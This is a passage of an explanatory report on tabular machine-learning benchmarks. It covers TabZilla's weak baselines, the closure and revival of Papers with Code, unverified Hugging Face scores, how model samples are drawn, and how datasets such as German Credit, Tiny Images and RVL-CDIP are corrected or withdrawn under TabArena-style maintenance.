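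Cross-validation takes about five times as much training, which was too slow for four of the larger TabZilla datasets. It can still favour settings that score well by chance, especially on very small datasets. Tschalzev and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed rule for which validation method suits which dataset. They recommend checking for lucky settings by comparing the chosen setting with the one that did best on the test rows. This is safe only as a diagnosis, because switching to the setting that did best there would mean tuning on the test data.

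### Findings that depended on the tuning

McElfresh and colleagues also used TabZilla to study which kinds of dataset suit neural networks and which suit tree-based models. For each dataset, they took the difference in log loss between the best neural network and the best tree-based model, then looked for dataset properties that correlated with this difference. Tschalzev and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 36 hardest datasets, first with the original results and then with their own results.

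| Property of the dataset | Original, 196 datasets | Original, 36 datasets | New, holdout | New, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rows (log) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Rows per feature | 0.55 | 0.73 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Typical correlation of a feature with the target (log) | −0.41 | −0.90 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Frequency of the rarest class (log) | −0.35 | −0.85 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

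A correlation of −0.90 means the property accounts for 81% of the variation in the difference between the two kinds of model. At −0.16, it accounts for less than 3%. With 36 datasets, a correlation has to be at least about 0.33 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the new correlations is that large.

The time limit may explain part of the original pattern. Training takes longer on large datasets, so slow models would have completed fewer trials on them. The number of rows would then predict both how well each model was tuned and how well it suited the data.

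The new analysis can't rule out weaker links, because it covers only 36 datasets, which McElfresh and colleagues had selected for difficulty. But its result matches that of the later TabArena analysis by Herre and colleagues, who had better-tuned models and also found no dataset property that reliably favoured either family.

The weak baselines also affected research on new methods. Tschalzev and colleagues list five papers from 2024 that compared their results only with TabZilla's published ones, including the one that introduced TabDPT. Beating TabZilla's stored results was poor evidence of progress, since ordinary tuning could have done the same. The new methods may still be good, and TabDPT later did well on TabArena.

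TabZilla uses train-test splits from OpenML that researchers had shared for years through OpenML-CC18, so someone had probably already matched its scores and may have beaten them. However, nobody keeps a reliable record of the best results. OpenML has a leaderboard for each task, but the latest entry on most of them is several years old.

Tschalzev and colleagues suggest that researchers always run at least one strong baseline themselves. They recommend LightGBM with 100 trials, five-fold cross-validation, no time limit and a range of settings from established AutoML software. This takes little enough compute to be practical for most studies, and they expect it to come close to the best achievable result on most datasets.

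TabArena's stored results are a much better baseline than TabZilla's because the models were tuned much more thoroughly. They still reflect their maintainers' choices, however. The TabPrep experiment showed that LightGBM and TabM can do considerably better on the same datasets with added features.

### Papers with Code and scores without predictions

For other kinds of data, the largest public store of results was Papers with Code. It began in 2018, linked papers to their code and datasets, and kept tables of the best published scores for each task. Longjohn and colleagues listed it in 2024 as one of six widely used benchmark repositories. Coursera reports that it covered more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and 1,000 tasks, citing a blog post by Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators.

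Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site in July 2025. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code shut down in July 2025* dates the closure to 24 or 25 July and reports that the old address then sent visitors to Hugging Face, which offered no equivalent set of result tables. The last public copy of the tables is still on GitHub as data files, but nobody updates it. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code API Reference* (2026) describes this copy as the standard source for the state of research before the closure. CodeSOTA runs a competing site, so it has an interest in stressing the gap, but Coursera also dates the closure to July 2025 and confirms that the data are still public.

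The archive is still useful for historical studies, such as the work by Koch and colleagues on how papers concentrate on a few datasets. It is a poor source of current baselines because its scores date from July 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since done much better in many areas.

Niels Rogge, who works at Hugging Face, began rebuilding Papers with Code at a new address in May 2026. He explained in his announcement, *Reviving Papers with Code* (posted as nielz_r), that AI agents read the papers and fill in the leaderboards, and that he was checking the results himself. He had started with influential papers that he knew held the best results. By August the site also had a search engine for people and AI agents, which Rogge describes in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (2026). Starting with the leading papers is a sensible way to show the best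 score on each task, but it leaves out ordinary and unsuccessful methods, so the tables can't show how well a typical method performs.

Hugging Face also stores scores with the models. Its *Evaluation Results* page explains that an entry needs only a benchmark, a task and a number. The date, the source and notes on how the test was run are optional. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and it appears with a "community" label while the proposal is open. A "verified" label requires that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular evaluation program. *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*, also from Hugging Face, shows how a program can download the resulting rankings, which include a field for the "verified" label.

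Hardly any scores seem to be marked as verified. Blanco (2026), in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face*, reports that the model developer VIDRAFT audited 1,108 entries on 44 official leaderboards in October 2026 and found none with that mark, including on the 11 leaderboards where its own model came first. The scores may well be correct, but small differences between them are hard to trust, such as the 0.05 points that separated first place from second on one leaderboard.

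The stored scores could also be too favourable because, according to Hugging Face, a model's developers can remove a disputed community score by closing the proposal. This protects them from false or careless results but also lets them remove accurate ones they don't like.

### What a sample of Hugging Face models represents

Researchers also use the models on Hugging Face as a sample of available models, for example to estimate how often models have memorized a benchmark. The result depends heavily on how they draw the sample, because a small number of models account for most use.

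Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025. Some of the researchers work at Hugging Face and had access to its internal logs. About 55% of the 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for 2.4% of all downloads, while 2,875 models (0.15%) accounted for 49.6%. A random sample therefore consists mostly of models that hardly anyone uses, and a list of the most downloaded models covers a tiny part of the collection.

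Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use because some software downloads old models automatically. One popular program for running language models, for instance, fetches a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. To reduce this effect, Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, and in some analyses counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The one-year limit also excludes real use of older models.

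Many popular entries are new versions of someone else's model. In the year to August 2025, three groups that mainly convert models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads of new models. Much of their work is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. A quantized copy usually behaves much like the original, so including both in a sample adds little information.

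Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose, produces even larger families. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models. One IBM language model had 146 descendants over several generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned.

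They found that models in the same family resemble each other more than randomly paired ones, and that two models fine-tuned from the same parent are more alike on average than a parent and a model fine-tuned from it. They compared the models' descriptions and labels, not their weights or answers, so the findings are only indirect evidence that the models behave alike. But fine-tuned models start from their parent's weights, so they very likely do. If the parent memorized a benchmark, its descendants may well have memorized it too.

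The 147 models in the IBM family would count as only about 1.1 independent models if their test results had a correlation of 0.9, according to the formula for related datasets in the section on duplicates.

Users often cannot find out what a model was trained on. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that models with disclosed and available training data made up 79% of downloads up to 2022 but only about 39% in 2025. The share is much lower when every model counts equally. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence. The two studies cover different models and probably define disclosure differently.

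Contamination is very hard to estimate from model descriptions when most of them omit the training data. Suppose 14% of models list their training data, and a tenth of those include a certain benchmark. The true share of models trained on that benchmark could be anywhere from 1.4%, if none of the other models used it, to 87.4%, if all of them did. The models that disclose their data can narrow this range only if the rest are similar, which is doubtful because developers who trained on test data have a reason not to mention it.

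Other documentation is incomplete too. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, a page describing the model, with a median length of 238 words. Within a family, cards tend to become shorter and rely more on templates. Some fine-tuned models also have a more permissive licence than their parent's terms allow. *When Models Meet Users* cites another study, of 1.82 million models, in which 96% failed a strict test by having at least one important field missing or wrong.

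Popular models are better documented on average. *Learning From the Best* (2026) describes a study that graded model cards from 0 to 5 and found higher grades among the 1,000 most downloaded models than among the 1,000 least downloaded. But *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) notes that poor documentation also affects models with thousands of downloads. A researcher who keeps only well-documented models will therefore get a sample more popular than the collection as a whole, and probably closer to the original model in each family.

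The best sample of models depends on the question. A study of what people are likely to encounter can reasonably weight models by recent downloads and count quantized copies towards the original. A study of how training methods affect results should take one or two models from each of several families. Tabular models are hard to study either way, because they made up only 0.1% of downloads in 2025.

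## How benchmarks are corrected and maintained

When someone finds a fault in a benchmark dataset, the repository can make only some of the corrections needed. Other collections hold copies, benchmark suites contain tasks built on the data, leaderboards store old scores, and published papers stay as they are.

### From a fault report to a new version

A researcher who finds errors in the target column of an OpenML dataset can report them on GitHub, and the site's administrators can withdraw the dataset's active status. Bischl and colleagues describe OpenML's governance as merit-based, so the people who decide are mostly volunteers who already do much of the work.

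The corrected table becomes a new version with its own ID, and someone then has to create new tasks for it and add them to a suite. Until that happens, the old tasks still use the faulty table, and the runs stored with them keep their scores. Others can therefore repeat the original experiments. However, Bischl and colleagues acknowledge that OpenML is not yet integrated with papers, so a reader of an older study is unlikely to learn that its data have since been corrected.

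UCI doesn't handle errors consistently either. It published the corrected German Credit data as a separate dataset and left the original without a warning, but it added a warning to the liver dataset's page.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Some datasets are withdrawn altogether. Tiny Images was a collection of nearly 80 million photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered them in 2006 by entering more than 53,000 nouns into image search engines. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that the labels included racist and misogynistic slurs. The creators took the dataset offline that June and asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. They decided against cleaning it because it had too many images to check by hand and people can't reliably recognise what such small images show.

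The withdrawal of Tiny Images did not cover datasets made from it. Researchers still use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which consist of images that students selected from Tiny Images and relabelled. Using them is easier to defend than using the full collection, because the new labels are ordinary words such as "truck". Nobody can check how many people deleted their copies of the full collection.

Luccioni, Corry and colleagues studied such withdrawals in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022). They found that there was no standard procedure and that several datasets continued to circulate after their creators had withdrawn them. They proposed that creators publish the reasons for a withdrawal, its timetable, a way to appeal and rules for any remaining use. They also called for a central archive to track changes and withdrawals, and for publishers to check whether new papers used withdrawn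 data.

Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors should not use datasets that their creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise them. The code links to a list of known cases. The rule gives reviewers a reason to object, but it applies only to papers at that conference and doesn't cover datasets such as German Credit, which are faulty but still officially available.

### A benchmark corrected by outsiders

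People other than a dataset's creators can also publish corrections. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into types such as letters, invoices and CVs. RVL-CDIP dates from 2015 and has 400,000 pages made public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Of the 34 papers Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 tested document classification only on this dataset.

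In a review of every page, about 10.5% of the labels were judged wrong, ranging from 1.5% for CVs to 31.3% for letters. About 35% of the test pages had a copy or near-copy in the training set. Lawyers' identification codes appear on 92% of the pages, and a classifier given only features of these codes was right 69% of the time. Nearly 16,000 documents contained sensitive personal data, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers.

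The highest published accuracy on the original data is 98.8%, so the model's predictions differed from only 1.2% of the test labels. If 10.5% of those labels are wrong, the model must have repeated the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the test pages. However, the original creators never published category definitions, so Larson and Leach had to write their own, and some of the labels they judged wrong may reflect a different definition of a letter.

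Larson and Leach corrected the labels, dealt with the copies and codes, and replaced the personal data with invented equivalents. Replacing the personal data changed none of one model's predictions on 445 CVs. They retrained 13 models on the corrected data, and each scored 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points higher than under the original conditions. The best, LayoutLMv3, reached 96.5%. Scores probably rose because consistent labels are easier to learn, which outweighed the loss of the copies and codes.

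The audit is good evidence that a large correction is feasible, but it came 11 years after the dataset and builds on five earlier papers by the same team. Other researchers may not adopt the new version, just as the major benchmarks seem not to include the cleaned NASA defect data.

### TabArena's rules

TabArena is designed to avoid this problem by being maintained like software. Its core maintainers are Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker, Andrej Tschalzev and David Holzmüller. Erickson and colleagues set out separate rules for adding models, results and datasets.

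Anyone can propose a model for TabArena. The code must be public, run within TabArena's common software and pass its automatic tests. The contributor must recommend default settings and a range of settings to search, and must remain reachable in case the code breaks. If the contributor didn't invent the model, someone must ask its inventors to check the implementation. Two maintainers must approve each model. Maintainers can also remove a model if its code has serious bugs, if nobody can maintain it or if newer models consistently beat it.

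A proposed model should first do well on TabArena-Lite, which uses one train-test split for each of the 51 datasets instead of the full benchmark's 816 splits. A first test therefore takes about one-sixteenth of the compute. Because of this screening, the leaderboard mostly shows promising models, so readers can't use it to estimate how often new methods fail.

To add results, contributors submit their code and a statement that they used the test data properly and did not manipulate the scores. If they ask for verification, the maintainers rerun a random sample of splits from different datasets. If someone falsified the results for five of the 51 datasets and the maintainers checked ten datasets at random, the maintainers would catch at least one of the five about 68% of the time. But rerunning the code can't reveal that a model's designers tuned it on the test rows, because its scores would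 be the same the second time.

Dataset contributors answer the checklist described earlier, and accepted datasets join the next version of the benchmark. "socmob", a 1,156-row dataset for a study of how fathers' occupations relate to their sons', failed the question about who would benefit from better predictions, because the researchers wanted to measure that relationship and nobody needed to predict it more accurately.

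TabArena also runs AutoGluon, a pipeline that combines several kinds of model, as a reference for what a practitioner could easily achieve on each dataset. AutoGluon is still under development, so the reference changes over time. The first version of the leaderboard used AutoGluon 1.3.

### What has changed since 2025

The table summarises the version history that TabArena published up to December 2025.

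| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 0.1.0 | First leaderboard |
| June 2025 | 0.1.1 | Some models rerun on graphics processors, separate rankings for subsets of the datasets |
| 22 November 2025 | 0.1.2 | Six new models, newer versions of three others, AutoGluon 1.4, some measures recalculated |
| 27 November 2025 | 0.1.2.1 | Tuning starts from each model's default settings |
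| 11 December 2025 | 0.1.2.2 | One new model |

Four of the seven new models were unverified. Erickson and colleagues had planned to put unverified submissions on a separate leaderboard, but by then the main leaderboard included them and marked them in a column. New models appear sooner this way, but readers have to check that column to see which ones are unverified.

By June 2026 the leading methods had changed. When TabArena appeared, the top three models were two neural networks, RealMLP and TabM, and the tree-based LightGBM, all trained separately on each dataset. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied version 0.1.4 of the leaderboard that month, shows four foundation models ahead of all three. These are the ratings of some of the main entries:

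| Entry | Type | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.5 | Reference pipeline | 1695 |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1673 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 1624 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | Foundation model | 1600 |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1596 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1513 |
| LightGBM | Trees | 1433 |
| LimiX | Foundation model | 1361 |

TabPFN-3's lead of 240 points over LightGBM corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. AutoGluon's lead over TabPFN-3 is only 22 points, well within the uncertainty of either rating.

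The ranking has continued to change. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* reported that the strongest version of the model it introduces beat AutoGluon 1.6 on 79% or 82% of the splits, depending on AutoGluon's configuration. LimiX ranked below LightGBM in June, but its successor, LimiX-2, is one of the strongest models in the first section's comparison. By November the leaderboard had 99 entries, according to *TabAbax*.

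TabArena's maintainers have so far updated its models much more than its data. The number of datasets has stayed at 51, and the version history to December 2025 lists no corrections to any of them, although TabArena's source for German Credit has a faulty code table and its software-defect dataset seems to contain many repeated rows. Developers have been able to tune on the same 51 public datasets throughout, so some of the newer models' lead may come from fitting that suite.

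The maintainers have put most of their new data work into BeyondArena, which has its own ranking. Purucker and colleagues re-examined 304 datasets they had considered for TabArena, including all the accepted ones, and revised the selection rules. In all, they examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, about one in eight. At least one of four curators reviewed each accepted dataset, and two or more reviewed 51% of them. They tried using AI agents for some of this work, with limited success.

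They also published a notebook for each dataset, with the exact code that turns the source files into a test task. Anyone who finds a mistake in that code can point to the line that caused it, then change the line and rerun the notebook to build a corrected version, though this can't correct errors in the source files. This is a considerable improvement on OpenML, where users often can't tell what an uploader did to the data.

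### Correction and comparability

Correcting a benchmark makes its new scores more accurate but harder to compare with the old ones. Suppose version 1.0 of the bank's dataset wrongly records that borrower 9 repaid, and the longer rule from the first section scores 75% on the test rows. The bank corrects the error in version 1.1, and the same rule then scores 100%. A new method that also scores 100% on version 1.1 would seem 25 points better than the published result, although the old rule does equally well on that version.

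If the rule's predictions are available, anyone can rescore them against the corrected label. If the error had been in a training row, such as borrower 6's, the program would have to learn the rule again, which takes more computation. Correcting a label in TabArena would usually require this retraining. TabArena divides each dataset into three parts and tests on each in turn, so every row is used for training in two thirds of the splits. Correcting one label in a small dataset would require roughly 400,000 new training runs for the 13 models that TabArena's first round tuned with cross-validation. This may be one reason its datasets have changed so little.

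LayoutLMv3's 96.5% on the corrected version of RVL-CDIP is not directly comparable with the record of 98.8% on the original, because the scores come from different models and different data. The corrected test better measures whether a model can classify documents, so the lower score may represent more ability. Larson and Leach avoid this problem by comparing each retrained model with its own result under the original conditions.

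Scores can also stop being comparable even when the data stay the same. Since version 0.1.2.1, TabArena's record of tuning progress has started from the default settings, which changes how much trying only a few others appears to help. TabArena also limits each setting to an hour and accepts results from any hardware, so a model that ran out of time in 2025 might finish training on a faster computer in 2027. Erickson and colleagues record the hardware so that others can check for this.

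TabArena archives its older leaderboards after major changes, which helps readers of earlier papers. As of January 2026, though, the code page for *TabArena: A Living Benchmark for Machine Learning on Tabular Data* listed no formal releases. Researchers who want others to repeat a comparison therefore need to record the exact state of the code they used, as well as the leaderboard version.

A practical compromise is to release corrections in batches and rerun a few established methods on the old and new versions. This shows how much of any change in scores comes from the data. TabArena fixes a default random forest at 1000 Elo, but that is not enough to separate out the effect of the data, because the other ratings still depend on the datasets and competitors.

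### How the remedies compare

Corrections and withdrawals deal with faults after publication. Other remedies try to prevent them or to make public test data less useful for tuning.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected version | Wrong labels, leaks, copies | Expert checking and new training runs | Changes scores where people use it, but adoption can be slow |
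| Warning | Misunderstood columns, unsuitable uses | Low | UCI and OpenML warn about the liver data, but KEEL still presents the wrong task |
| Withdrawal | Serious harm or illegal content | Loss of past comparisons and of material for audits | Stops official downloads, but copies continue to circulate |
| Hidden test set | Tuning on test rows, memorised labels | Someone must run the tests and guard the data | Little overfitting in most Kaggle competitions studied |
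| Renewed data | Contamination and long-term tuning | New data and new baselines every time | New ImageNet photographs lowered scores but hardly changed the ranking |
| Required documentation | Missing information about source and use | Authors' time | Repositories get more complete answers where they provide a fixed field |

With a hidden test set, competitors receive the features but not the labels, or they submit a program that the organisers run. Competitors can still infer labels from the scores of repeated submissions, so Kaggle bases its final ranking on rows not used for those scores. Hiding labels can't help the old UCI datasets, whose labels have been public for decades. It also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect the data. Groemping and other outsiders could trace errors in German Credit and RVL-CDIP only because the files were open.

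A test can stay open if its data are replaced before developers can adapt to them. LiveBench, one of the projects that inspired TabArena, does this for language models by regularly adding questions based on recent material. For tabular data, the US census surveys that Ding and colleagues used would be a convenient source, because new results appear every year. A model trained before a survey can't have memorised its rows. But a lower score on the new edition could mean either that the model had memorised older data or that the population had changed. Established methods have to be rerun on each edition to help separate these explanations.

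Renewing a benchmark is much harder for rare diseases or bankruptcies, where collecting enough cases can take years. Renewal also does little to fix bad labels or a column that leaks the target if the organisers prepare every edition the same way.

Requiring documentation takes curators less work because dataset creators write most of it. NeurIPS now requires a Croissant file with dataset papers, which should make missing details about collection and intended use less common. However, people may fill in a required field just to complete it, so the entries still need to be checked for accuracy. The requirement also covers only new submissions, while many of the problems in tabular benchmarks come from datasets that are decades old.

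The remedies therefore can't replace one another. German Credit needed a corrected version and a clear warning on the old one, and hiding its labels would not have helped. Better documentation would do little for a leaderboard that developers have tuned on for years, which needs new or hidden data instead.

### Who pays for maintenance

Nearly all of these remedies need people to keep working on them for years, and few repositories have money for that. Bischl and colleagues report that most of OpenML's support has been in kind. Leiden University used to provide the servers, and Eindhoven University of Technology does now. Employers let contributors work on the platform during working hours, and universities lend rooms for the week-long meetings where volunteers make many of the larger decisions.

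Bischl and colleagues say that OpenML needs money for hardware and maintenance at minimum, and realistically also for one or a few full-time developers. Research grants rarely cover these costs, because they tend to fund research staff and stand-alone results and often exclude software engineers. PhD students can do excellent work on such a platform, but they eventually graduate and leave.

The shortage has already affected reproducibility. Researchers can package an old experiment with all its software, but the package may still need to download data from OpenML, and the download fails if the server's interface has changed. OpenML used to keep every older interface working but stopped because it was too much work for volunteers. Researchers who want an experiment to still run in ten years should include the data in the package, if the licence allows it.

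UCI has relied on grants and students. The US National Science Foundation awarded $1.8 million for the upgrade announced in 2019. Besides a new website, UC Irvine planned to extract published performance figures automatically and let users validate their own results. The repository now has better descriptions, but it still stores no results. A grant can pay for rebuilding a repository, but someone still has to check donated datasets and answer fault reports after the money runs out.

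Companies can afford much more storage and computing. TabArena's raw results often take about 100 GB for each type of method, and Hugging Face hosts the TabArena leaderboard and the BeyondArena data. But a company can change its priorities. In July 2025 Bischl and colleagues published a plan to integrate OpenML with Papers with Code, and Meta closed Papers with Code about two weeks later. Academic hosting is not necessarily safer, since MLData, an earlier public repository, has also disappeared.

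Commercial support can also add to the conflicts of interest described in the section on selection. Erickson works at Amazon, and the BeyondArena paper lists Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, among its affiliations. Often only people with a stake in the results have the time and skill to maintain such a benchmark, which makes public code and stored predictions even more important.

Licences limit maintenance even when money is available. UCI's usual licence allows corrected copies, but the Kaggle competition rules that keep good datasets out of open suites also prevent outsiders from publishing corrected copies. Outsiders could instead publish a script that corrects the original files, much like BeyondArena's notebooks. Each user would have to get the files from Kaggle, and the script would be useless if Kaggle or the company that supplied the data removed the files.
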